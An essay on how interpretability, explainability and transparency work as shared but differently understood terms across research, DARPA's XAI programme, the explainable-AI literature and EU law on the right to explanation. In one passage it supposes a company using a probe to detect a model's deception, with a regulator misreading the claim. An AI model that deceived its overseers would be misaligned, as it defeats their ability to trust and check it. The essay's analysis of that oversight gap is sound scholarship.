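# Interpretability, explainability and transparency: one vocabulary in AI safety research, industry and regulation

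## What a boundary object is, and what the three words mean

Interpretability, explainability and transparency are the words people most often use when they want to know what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is doing and why. They need these words partly because most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that a training process adjusts automatically. Engineers can inspect every weight and still not know why the system gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is how far people can understand how such a model works. Explainability is how far someone can give reasons for its output to a particular audience, such as a patient or a court. Transparency is openness about the system or its maker, and can mean anything from models simple enough to read to published test reports and labels on chatbots.

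Those are rough meanings, and few groups keep to them. A safety researcher who asks for interpretability usually wants to trace a computation through a network's internal activity. A regulator who uses the same word may accept a paragraph of reasons that an ordinary person can follow, and a company may think first of the report it publishes with a new product. All of them can still sign the same statement of principles. Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for something that several groups share but each uses in its own way, so that they can cooperate without agreeing on its meaning. The concept helps in judging whether a shared vocabulary is useful or merely hides a disagreement.

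### Cooperation without consensus at a Berkeley museum

Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, and James Griesemer, a philosopher, gave the concept its standard form in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989). They studied the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939, to find out how people who agreed on little had built a successful research collection together.

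Annie Alexander, an amateur collector and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it. She wanted a record of California's wildlife before farms and towns displaced it, and had little interest in evolutionary theory. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, hoped to extend Darwin's theory by explaining how changing environments drive natural selection. For that he needed many animals, each with a place, a date and a description of its habitat. The amateur naturalists who collected for him enjoyed the expeditions and wanted scientific standing for conservation. Backwoods trappers wanted money, and university administrators wanted prestige and funding. Grinnell once had to soothe Alexander when the university's president measured her work in dollars.

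The same dead animal was useful to nearly all of these groups. Trappers could sell the skin, while collectors valued it as the result of a good trip and a way to preserve a small part of California. Grinnell could use the specimen as evidence if it came with notes; a zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label "is just dead meat". The groups' maps all showed the same outline of the state. Collectors and conservationists marked campsites, trails and good places to collect, while professional biologists shaded in "life zones", an ecological concept that meant little to anyone else. Collectors also filled in a standard form for each animal they caught, so that records from the desert and the mountains could be compared.

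The interests did collide. Alexander complained in 1911 that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. Grinnell dealt with such problems through strict rules for preserving, labelling and note-taking, down to the punctuation. The rules covered how to do the work but not why, so an amateur could follow them without knowing any biology and a professional could still use the result. Star and Griesemer give these standard methods as much credit for the museum's success as the boundary objects themselves, though people who borrow the concept can easily overlook this half of the study. They also concede a managerial bias, because the archives preserve the views of the director and the patron far better than those of the collectors, let alone the trappers. The collaboration may therefore have been less harmonious for the collectors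 and trappers than it appears in the archives.

By their definition, a boundary object is flexible enough to adapt to each group's needs, yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Its structure is loose in common use and tight in each group's own use. For example, the groups shared only an outline of "California", which each group turned into a detailed working map without having to adopt any other group's details.

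Star and Griesemer distinguish four types of boundary object, though they do not consider the list complete. A repository, such as a library or the museum itself, is an ordered store from which each group takes what it needs without negotiating over purposes. An ideal type is a description vague enough to fit many situations without fitting any of them exactly. Their example is the species, a concept that describes no individual specimen. Objects with coincident boundaries, such as the state of California, have the same edges for every group but different contents for each. Standardised forms carry the same information across distant sites by leaving out local peculiarities.

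### Star's limits, and whether a word can qualify

The paper had more than 6,300 citations in Google Scholar by April 2016, according to *Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016). Scholars had by then found boundary objects in cancer, gender, water and musical scores. People at Star's talks repeatedly asked her whether anything was not a boundary object.

Star's answer, *This is Not a Boundary Object*, appeared in 2010, the year she died. It named three components of the original idea. The first is interpretive flexibility, which means that the same object can be read in different ways. The second is how the work is arranged. Groups create a boundary object because they have a job to do together and need information in a certain form to do it. The third is movement between the vague common version and the precise local ones. Most people who cited her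 had kept only interpretive flexibility.

She illustrated the movement with a map of the brain. In a German translation of the essay in Star (2017), *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*, a collection of her papers, she describes how the Victorian physiologist David Ferrier mapped the functions of monkey brains by stimulating them electrically. He had no human subjects, so he copied the marked areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star likens this to explaining Cleveland's traffic with a plan of the Paris metro. The map was still a great success. It gave clinicians and laboratory physiologists something to point at and a basis for exchanging data, and a surgeon who needed an accurate map would adapt Ferrier's drawing to the operation. A boundary object can therefore be useful without being accurate, as long as somebody corrects it before accuracy matters.

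According to Huvila and colleagues' summary of Star's later position, an object also stops working as a boundary object when the communities around it are too large and mixed, or too small and alike. The first case is a concern for a vocabulary whose users include entire industries and governments.

A word alone can be a boundary object under the 1989 definition, which says the objects "may be abstract or concrete" and counts the species, a concept, among them. Star's own example of the American flag suggests otherwise. Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* reports that Star found little of interest in the fact that people read the flag differently; the concept is useful when it helps to trace the networks of people whose work is connected through the flag. Reading Sociology (2011), a blog that summarised Star's essay, similarly says the concept is most helpful where some formal organisation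 or infrastructure connects the users and they actively work together. Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner and co-author, adds in his preface to the German collection that the real question for her was *when* something is a boundary object.

On that reading, a word can qualify as a boundary object only if people use it in their work. "Species" qualified at Berkeley because people wrote species names on labels and drew up checklists from them. "Interpretability" comes closer to qualifying when it is a line in a funding programme or a test that a model must pass before release. Documents are even better candidates. One example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

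Differences in power also limit the concept. *Sorting Things Out*, the 1999 book by Bowker and Star, confines it to settings of relative equality. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, part of an online guide to the idea, illustrates this limit with the weights and measures that colonial regimes imposed on their subjects. Those were common standards, but nobody would call them a way of cooperating without consensus. The same caution applies when a legislature writes one meaning of "transparency" into a statute and backs it with fines. The legislature is then imposing the word rather than sharing it, though companies and courts may still have considerable room to interpret what the statute requires.

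### Two rival descriptions

The historian of physics Peter Galison offered a different account of how unlike groups work together. In *Image and Logic* (1997), he borrowed from anthropology the idea of peoples who trade without sharing a culture. Sims, in *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy*, describes Galison's "trading zone" as a space where scientists with different concepts and practices have to coordinate and, because the problem is largely one of language, develop a kind of pidgin. A pidgin is a simplified language, more limited than either of the languages it draws on, that both sides understand well enough to trade.

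Sims treats the two ideas as compatible and suggests that trading zones can work through boundary objects. But the ideas imply different things about a shared vocabulary. In a trading zone, people from different fields who work together should come to use a few terms in the same pared-down sense, whatever their colleagues in their own fields mean by them. With a boundary object, people can cooperate for decades while still meaning different things by the same term. If lawyers and engineers who work together on AI come to apply a few shared terms to the same cases in the same way, Galison's picture fits them better than Star's.

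Alternatively, the word may be so vague that it commits nobody to anything. Star described a similar case from the early 1990s, although she told the story for another purpose. She was studying biologists who were sequencing the genome of a nematode worm and were supposed to share data through a new computer system. Laboratories told her by telephone that they used the system, but when she visited, nobody could find it. When she pressed them, they insisted that they were using it, in the sense that they were just about to. Star thought they were honest, but their agreement that they "used" the system did not mean that anyone was working with it.

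Huvila and colleagues say there is a fine line between a boundary object that is vague enough and one that is too indefinite. They cite Westbrook and Finn, who studied the network of agencies that deal with violence between partners in 2012 and found that differing priorities could leave gaps between the agencies' policies, with serious consequences for survivors. A vague shared term is useful when someone makes it more precise for their own group's work, as Grinnell's staff did when they turned "preserve California" into labels, forms and shelves. A company that endorses transparency but changes nothing it measures, writes or publishes has not made the term more precise.

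### Competing definitions of the three words

Even within computer science, the definitions differ. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, which makes explanation part of interpretability. Tim Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses interpretability and explainability to mean the same thing: how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 for keeping the two terms strictly separate. She calls a model interpretable only if people can follow the model itself, and she distrusts the "explanations" that a second program produces for a model nobody can follow.

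The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) distinguishes explainability from interpretability differently. It uses explainability for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability for what the system's output means given its intended purpose. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, therefore counts as explainability under the framework.

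"Transparency" also has no settled meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) uses it to mean an understanding of the mechanism by which a model works, which makes it one branch of interpretability. In the NIST framework, it means the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. A company could therefore achieve transparency in the NIST sense, but not in Lipton's, with a good website.

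A small invented model shows how much the three words can differ in meaning. Suppose a hospital uses a scorecard to predict which patients will soon be back, so that a nurse can phone them after discharge. Patients get two points for each hospital stay in the past year, three for living alone and one for being over 75. Anyone with five points or more gets a call. An 80-year-old who lives alone and has had one stay in the past year scores six.

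The scorecard is about as interpretable as a model can be, since anyone who can add can work out the result. Explaining that result is harder. If the patient had lived with someone, the score would have been three, and without the earlier hospital stay it would have been four. In either case, no nurse would have called. "Because you live alone" and "because you were in hospital before" are therefore both true explanations, and somebody has to choose between them. Neither explains why living alone should count for three points, and the arithmetic doesn't explain it either. The scorecard may also not be transparent at all, because the hospital can keep it private and never tell patients that it exists.

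Suppose the hospital now replaces the scorecard with a neural network trained on full medical records, and publishes everything about it, including the weights, the training data (suitably anonymised) and the error rates. The system is very transparent in the sense of openness, but it is far less interpretable than the scorecard because nobody can follow the network's computation. To give patients a reason, the hospital adds a feature attribution, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly, and the field of explainable AI grew quickly around such methods. The patient now reads that living alone contributed most, which makes the system more explainable even though the network is no easier to read. The stated reason may still not be faithful, meaning that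 it may not accurately reflect what the network computed, and the patient cannot check whether it does.

### Lipton's objection, and a proposal for testing

In his paper, Lipton argues against treating interpretability as a single property that models have to varying degrees. He first looked at why people wanted it and found motives that do not reduce to one another: to trust a model, to discover causes in the world, to know whether the model will work in new conditions, to get useful information from it, and to check that its decisions are fair. He then looked at what researchers offered as interpretability and sorted it into transparency, in his sense, and post-hoc interpretation.

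He divides transparency further into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and each weight has a meaning that can be put into words. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will reach a single best solution. The hospital's scorecard with three lines is both simulatable and decomposable. If it had five thousand lines, each line would still be clear, but the scorecard would no longer be simulatable because no one could hold the calculation in their head. If the lines were also built from obscure statistical combinations of the records, it would not be decomposable either.

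Lipton concludes that linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the scorecard does, are not automatically more interpretable than deep neural networks, contrary to a common assumption. The training of linear models is better understood, but to match a network's accuracy they often need large numbers of heavily processed inputs, while the network can work from nearly raw ones. He also warns that a post-hoc explanation can be plausible but misleading, particularly if its designers tune it to please its readers. Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should therefore say which property they mean and what purpose it serves. The shared word may still be useful, but it alone cannot support a conclusion about a particular model.

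Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted something more practical. They complained that researchers tended to rely on knowing interpretability when they saw it, and they proposed three kinds of evaluation instead. The most demanding tests real people on the real task, for example by measuring whether doctors' diagnoses improve when they receive the model's explanations. A less demanding version simplifies the task, so volunteers might see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output, or say what change in the input would alter it. The least demanding uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of branches in a decision tree. A stand-in is only as good as the evidence that it tracks human understanding, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where experiments with people have already validated that class of model, or where such experiments would be premature or unethical.

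They also argued that not every system needs to be interpretable. Nobody needs to understand a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because mistakes matter little or people know the problem well enough to trust the system. Interpretability is needed when designers cannot write down everything they want from a system, as with safety or fairness, and have to look at its reasoning to see what they left out. In Star's terms, the proposal keeps the broad word in common use but makes it more precise in local use, by requiring each user to state which people, task and measurement it refers to.

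### The concept applied to AI

Others have already applied the idea of a boundary object to AI. *AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026), a paper for a workshop on explainable AI in Barcelona, criticizes researchers for designing explanations for one audience at a time, when in medicine an AI-informed decision passes between several people with unequal knowledge and authority. Drawing on a case study of how people communicate diagnoses, it recommends that these people develop a vocabulary together, negotiate explanations over several rounds and continue to govern the result. It also proposes measuring how closely their interpretations align, how much translation each person has to do and how easily someone can contest an explanation.

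These suggestions are sensible for a clinic, but they reverse the borrowed concept. The paper presents the design of explanations as a way to build consensus, whereas Star developed the boundary object to explain how people cooperate without it. Perhaps medicine does need consensus, since vagueness won't help a patient and a doctor who finish a consultation with different ideas of "high risk". In that case, something closer to Galison's pidgin would suit the clinic better.

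Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, applies the idea to the phrase "AI safety". In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety meant protection from harms such as discrimination in the ordinary use of a system. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang argues that the phrase still let different communities collaborate, citing a 2023 presidential executive order that put civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity under one heading. In Wang's view, seeing safety as a boundary object reopens political arguments that talk of catastrophe tends to close.

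The essay is persuasive about flexibility but less so about shared work. An executive order that lists everybody's concerns may be a joint effort, or it may be several separate policies in one document. Telling which would require studying whether any of the agencies that carried it out needed the others.

### Three tests

This literature has no ready standard for judging words that circulate among laboratories, companies and legislatures. The three questions below are an attempt at one. They draw on Star's work but are not hers, and they apply to every case that follows.

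1. Did the shared word make joint action possible?
2. Could each group turn it into a working definition?
3. Did anyone notice conflicts between the definitions before a decision relied on them?

Joint action has to mean more than a common statement. A programme that pays psychologists and computer scientists to run experiments together would count, as would a rule that both companies and regulators apply. It is harder to judge whether the action would have happened anyway under another name.

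A working definition is specific enough that a test could show it is not met. "Our models should be understandable" is too vague for that. A group could instead use "volunteers who see the explanation predict the model's output better than volunteers who do not", which is testable even if it captures only part of what the group cares about.

Star and Griesemer had less reason to dwell on unnoticed conflicts, because a mismatch at the museum meant a damaged skull, and Alexander could see the damage when the animal came in. With AI, the damage may be invisible. Suppose a company shows that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, detects one kind of deception in laboratory tests. The company calls this interpretability, which is correct by its own definition. A regulator reads the claim, takes the word to mean that people understand how the model reaches its decisions,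 and approves the release. The two have acted together, each with a definition it can work with, but the approval depends on an understanding of the model that nobody has.

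## DARPA's Explainable AI programme and the field around it

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI). The programme defined the broad word "explainable" in a way that teams could test on people. Thousands of papers have since used the name, but only a minority report such tests.

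### What DARPA wanted

DARPA's problem was that the machine-learning systems with the best results tended to be the hardest to understand. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to pursue from a system that searches huge collections of data and raises many false alarms. Similarly, it is hard to choose suitable missions for an autonomous vehicle without knowing how it makes decisions. The paper is an insiders' account, as David Gunning managed the programme and David Aha led its evaluation team.

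DARPA reportedly preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted explanations that worked for people and drew on the psychology of explanation. Under the agency's definition, a system had to explain its reasons to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it would behave in future. Exposing the mechanism was not enough, since early AI programs could list every logical step in their reasoning and the lists often didn't help users understand it. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the intended user as an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning.

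Research began in May 2017 and was to last four years. The first 18 months were for building and demonstrating the first systems, and the remaining 30 were for further development and evaluation. Eleven teams built the systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed the psychology of explanation and worked out how to measure whether an explanation had succeeded. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

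DARPA expected progress from three approaches. The first was to alter neural networks so that they learned features people could name. A team at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could list both as reasons for classifying an object as a bicycle. The second was to build models with a readable structure from the start, as a team at the University of Texas at Dallas did with models related to decision trees. The third was to experiment on a finished model and infer a simpler one that approximated it. Charles River Analytics, a research company, built CAMEL, a system that added or removed concepts, recorded how the model's output changed, and turned the resulting causal model into a narrative for the user.

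"Explainable" therefore covered research on model internals, readable models and post-hoc explanations. All the projects were meant to help end users understand AI systems better.

### How the teams tested explanations

Gunning and Aha admit that an automatic measure of explainability would have been convenient, but they insist on experiments with people. The evaluation plan had users perform a task under four conditions: with a conventional system that explained nothing, and with the team's new system giving full, partial or no explanations. The new system uses the same underlying model with and without explanations, so comparing those conditions shows what the explanations contribute.

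The evaluators planned to measure users' satisfaction, their success at the task, and their mental model, meaning how well they understood the system and could predict what it would do in new situations. They also planned to measure "appropriate trust", which requires users to know when to follow the system and when to disregard it. Measuring satisfaction separately from understanding was wise, because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their predictions.

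The CAMEL team reported encouraging results in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), its own retrospective on the programme. Participants did a task alone, then with an AI system that gave no explanations, and then with explanations. The explanations improved both the participants' mental models and the joint performance of person and machine. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, which makes practice a less likely cause of the gain. It also had to overcome what it called "impressively wrong mental models" that participants had formed of the AI. The team concluded that people who understood the system better worked with it better.

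This was one team's study of its own system, and the team had balanced the task so that the AI would be useful in some situations and weak in others, which is where explanations can help most. The study still shows that DARPA's definition was workable, because the explanations could have failed the test. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review connected with the programme, set a similar standard, under which a successful explanation lets users predict what the AI will do, including when it will be wrong.

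### How the name spread

To trace how the wider field developed, three researchers at the CNIL, France's data protection authority, collected more than 16,000 publications through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025, *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*). They found that the use of "explainable AI" and related terms grew suddenly from 2016 and gradually displaced "interpretability", previously the usual term. They connect the change with DARPA's programme.

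The timing fits only loosely. Their article dates the launch to 2015, which may refer to the planning, while an abstract they wrote a year earlier gives 2016. DARPA issued its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016, and the teams started work nine months later, so papers that DARPA paid for cannot account for a rise in 2016. The announcement and the prospect of funding may still have encouraged people to adopt the term. Independently of DARPA, the success of neural networks was giving researchers a reason to study explanation.

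Some of the growth also came from a change of label. In *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) assembled 5,199 papers and noted that the field's terminology is much newer than its research. Counting papers that use the term "explainable AI" will therefore exaggerate how suddenly the work began. The collection does show real expansion beyond computer science, with spurts in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and a growing share of papers whose authors come from different disciplines.

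New researchers brought new reasons for wanting explanations. Berkouk and colleagues found that by 2017 authors were citing the EU's data protection law as a motive. Fairness was another motive for Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), who wanted explanations to help find bias in training data. Their paper, *Explaining Explanations*, also warned that nobody was assessing the explanations systematically. In 2021 Saeed and Omlin's survey of surveys, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, sorted the motives into five groups: regulation, science, industry, the development of models, and the concerns of users and society. They also found no agreement on what "explainability" and "interpretability" meant, and proposed new definitions of both.

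Trust was a motive for explainable AI from the beginning, but its meaning changed. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) reported the agency's view that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail. But DARPA's evaluation plan also gave credit for well-founded distrust. According to Berkouk and colleagues, much of the later literature presents explanations as a condition for getting users to accept and adopt AI. An explanation that discouraged adoption by revealing a serious flaw would fail by that standard, although it would succeed by DARPA's.

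### Does the field shield AI from criticism?

The French researchers first presented their work at a conference in July 2024, when they had collected about 12,000 papers. The abstract, *Heterogeneity without controversy* (2024), reports that techniques for explaining AI differ in the calculations they use, in what they examine and even in what would make an explanation correct. These differences ought to provoke arguments, but the researchers saw almost none. A companion abstract, *The field of explainable AI* (2024), attributes the variety partly to the opportunism of AI practitioners caught between commercial strategies and institutions that demand explanations.

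The 2025 article reports that literature reviews make up at least five times as large a share of publications on explainable AI as of those on comparable topics in computer science. It also reports that nearly 60 of the 100 most cited authors in the field had published nothing on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, before working on explainable AI. Only ten of the 100 most cited AI researchers appear in the collection, and only one of them co-wrote any of its 100 most cited papers.

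Berkouk and colleagues infer from this that the leading AI researchers improve the models while a mixed and less powerful group deals with the complaints. They call explainable AI a "frontier space" between AI development and the public. In their account, the field absorbs criticism, answers regulators and supplies tools, "however imperfect", that help to justify deploying systems, which lets mainstream AI development continue undisturbed. They present this as a hypothesis and stress that individual researchers do not intend the collective effect.

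The hypothesis would explain why negative results about the methods have had so little effect. The article cites a theoretical result that some popular techniques can, in certain cases, do no better than guessing how an input influences a model. Proofs that certain goals cannot all be met at once reshaped the debate in algorithmic fairness research, but according to the article, researchers in explainable AI mostly kept producing new methods.

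But each of the figures also has a more ordinary explanation. A young field that draws on medicine, law and psychology needs more reviews than a settled one, because newcomers from each discipline need an introduction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) observes that many existing surveys cover a single application or family of methods. Searching by label may further inflate the share of reviews, because a review is likely to have "explainable AI" in its title, whereas a paper on one technique may mention only that technique. The factor of five is hard to interpret because the French article does not name the topics it used for comparison.

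The evidence from researchers' careers is similarly ambiguous. Deep learning took off only around 2012, so many capable people who turned to explanation a few years later would have had no earlier publications on deep learning. DARPA had brought in psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction, and a field that followed its example would naturally have many outsiders. Most prominent researchers stay close to their own specialism, which could explain their absence from this field. It would help to know how many of the same 100 have worked on other topics, such as privacy or making models robust.

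Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argue that their field is unsettled because it developed methods before deciding what they were for. They used a language model to classify 617 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% introduced new methods, while only 11% formally defined what the explanations should achieve. Researchers can recognise a better image classifier by its accuracy, but they have no comparable measure for explanations. The lack of such a measure could be enough to make methods pile up, whether or not they protected anybody from criticism.

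The same authors surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents could name several goals: 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to find faults in a model. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations, which suggests that the field does not work mainly to satisfy regulators. Fifteen said the explanations had helped significantly and another 11 said moderately. The group was small, however, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

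Longo and colleagues wrote before the French study, but their defence of the field bears on it. They concede that researchers have not agreed on priorities or on how to evaluate explanations, and they list 27 open problems. They also point to practical successes. One classifier appeared to recognise horses but was relying on a copyright watermark that often appeared in pictures of horses. Highlighting the parts of an image that a classifier relies on can expose this kind of error. This use of explanations helps developers directly, which is different from using them to keep critics away.

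The French authors also go too far in claiming that almost nobody argues about these matters. Zachary Lipton had criticised the vagueness of the vocabulary by 2016, and Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining unreadable models is a basic challenge to the whole field. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, describe long-standing disputes over which techniques count as explanations at all. The French authors' claim that these arguments have not led to common standards is better supported.

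Berkouk and colleagues make a good case that outside demands shaped the field and that its foundations are weak. Their evidence does not establish that explainability acts as a shield against criticism, because it concerns only who writes the papers and what kind they write. Showing that would require evidence of an effect on other people, such as a regulator dropping an objection because a company has supplied an explanation, and the article documents no such case. Moshkovitz and colleagues lend the idea some indirect support when they report that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. If explanations change so few decisions, one possible reason for continuing to produce them is reassurance.

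### What the shared name achieved

DARPA's programme does well on the first of the three tests, joint action. Psychologists helped to design experiments for teams of machine-learning researchers, and a government laboratory prepared a common framework for running them. Some of the technical work would surely have happened without the programme, since researchers were already publishing methods for explaining unreadable models in 2016, but the common experiments seem less likely to have happened. In the wider field, authors from different disciplines increasingly write papers together, though a joint paper is weaker evidence of cooperation than a joint experiment.

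The second test is whether the terms have working definitions, and here the programme and the field differ. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations on people. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search missed any study whose abstract used other words. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) identified 607 papers with user studies. Estimates from samples of conference papers are also higher, at 11% in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues and one in five in an earlier survey of 300 papers that Suh and colleagues cite.

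Even one in five is low for a field that aims to explain AI systems to people. The tests that exist are often poor. Suh and colleagues found many that only asked participants whether the output was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the studies they examined were not reproducible.

Many machine-learning researchers use a different working definition from DARPA's. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness to the model's computation. DARPA's measures focused on users, and even an explanation's accuracy was something for users to rate. The two standards can conflict, since a faithful explanation may be useless to an analyst. An unfaithful one may help the analyst predict the system's behaviour in familiar situations but mislead them when conditions change.

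Some people noticed early on that the shared word hid such differences. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) said that lawyers, regulators, engineers and philosophers agreed on the importance of explainable AI, but that "very few stop to check what they are agreeing to". But the third test requires someone to notice the differences before a decision relies on the word, and often nobody does. Of the 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not evaluated whether the explanation was faithful or had assumed that it was.

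## The right to an explanation in European law

Most papers on explainable AI never test their explanations on people. In the European Union, a person who receives a useless explanation of a decision can complain to a regulator and go to court, at least if a machine made the decision alone. Lawyers disagreed for almost nine years about whether the right to an explanation existed.

### The wording of the GDPR and the dispute over it

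The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

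Article 22 does not mention explanations. The closest binding provisions are Articles 13, 14 and 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access. Only Recital 71, part of the preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help judges interpret a regulation but are not themselves law.

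Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, predicted that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They were writing for machine-learning researchers and asked what an explanation would have to contain. They thought it should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could ask whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority, or which inputs mattered most. Goodman and Flaxman saw little hope of explaining the weights of a deep neural network.

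Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR contained only a limited "right to be informed". On their reading, an organisation had to describe in general how its system worked, but nobody could demand the reasons for a particular decision. They noted that legislators seemed to have deliberately dropped a right to such reasons from an earlier draft. If they were right, a bank could tell all its customers that it considered income, age and payment history, without having to tell a rejected applicant why it had refused them.

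Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought that both sides had strayed from the text. They agreed that the GDPR had no "single, neat statutory provision" called a right to explanation, but argued that Articles 13 to 15 amounted to one. The question was still open a year after the law took effect. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper for people who build large computer systems, summarised the opposing positions and said that the debate had only just begun.

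### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that settled much of the dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and did not have to tell her more.

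The company had told CK a score, and that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". Strangely, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the company had broken the GDPR, because CK could not understand how it had predicted her behaviour. The ruling was final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

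CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide what the company had to tell her. It appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose: the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that the accuracy of its explanation could be checked. The Vienna court believed that nothing less would allow such a check. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, what the GDPR required.

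The Court of Justice paused CK's case until it had decided SCHUFA, another case about credit scores. That ruling matters for CK's case because the phone operator had refused her, while Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the assessment. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply to a scoring company even when its client makes the final decision.

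### What the judges required

In CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union began with a problem of translation. The GDPR is law in every official language of the EU, and the word for "meaningful" differs slightly in sense between them. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful" and the Romanian one for "relevant", while the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can suggest both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court resolved this interpretive flexibility by deciding that the meanings complement one another and that all of them count. It did much the same with "logic", which the Czech text renders as "procedure" and the Polish as "principles".

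The judges then reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest automated decisions, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for them. They therefore read Article 15 in the light of Recital 71 and found "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's case. On this central point the Court disagreed with Wachter and colleagues. Its reasoning is closest to that of Selbst and Powles, who had found the right in the same articles.

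The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, however complex the system is. The judges held that a complex mathematical formula, a central item on the expert's list, is not enough on its own. Neither is a detailed description of every step, because ordinary people would not find either concise and intelligible. A company may still supply the formula as an extra, and it could help a court check what the company has said.

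The judges also suggested that, in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter had helped to introduce the idea to this debate in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), as a way of serving people's interests without explaining a system's internal logic. The same paper maintained that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, but the Court has now recognised one.

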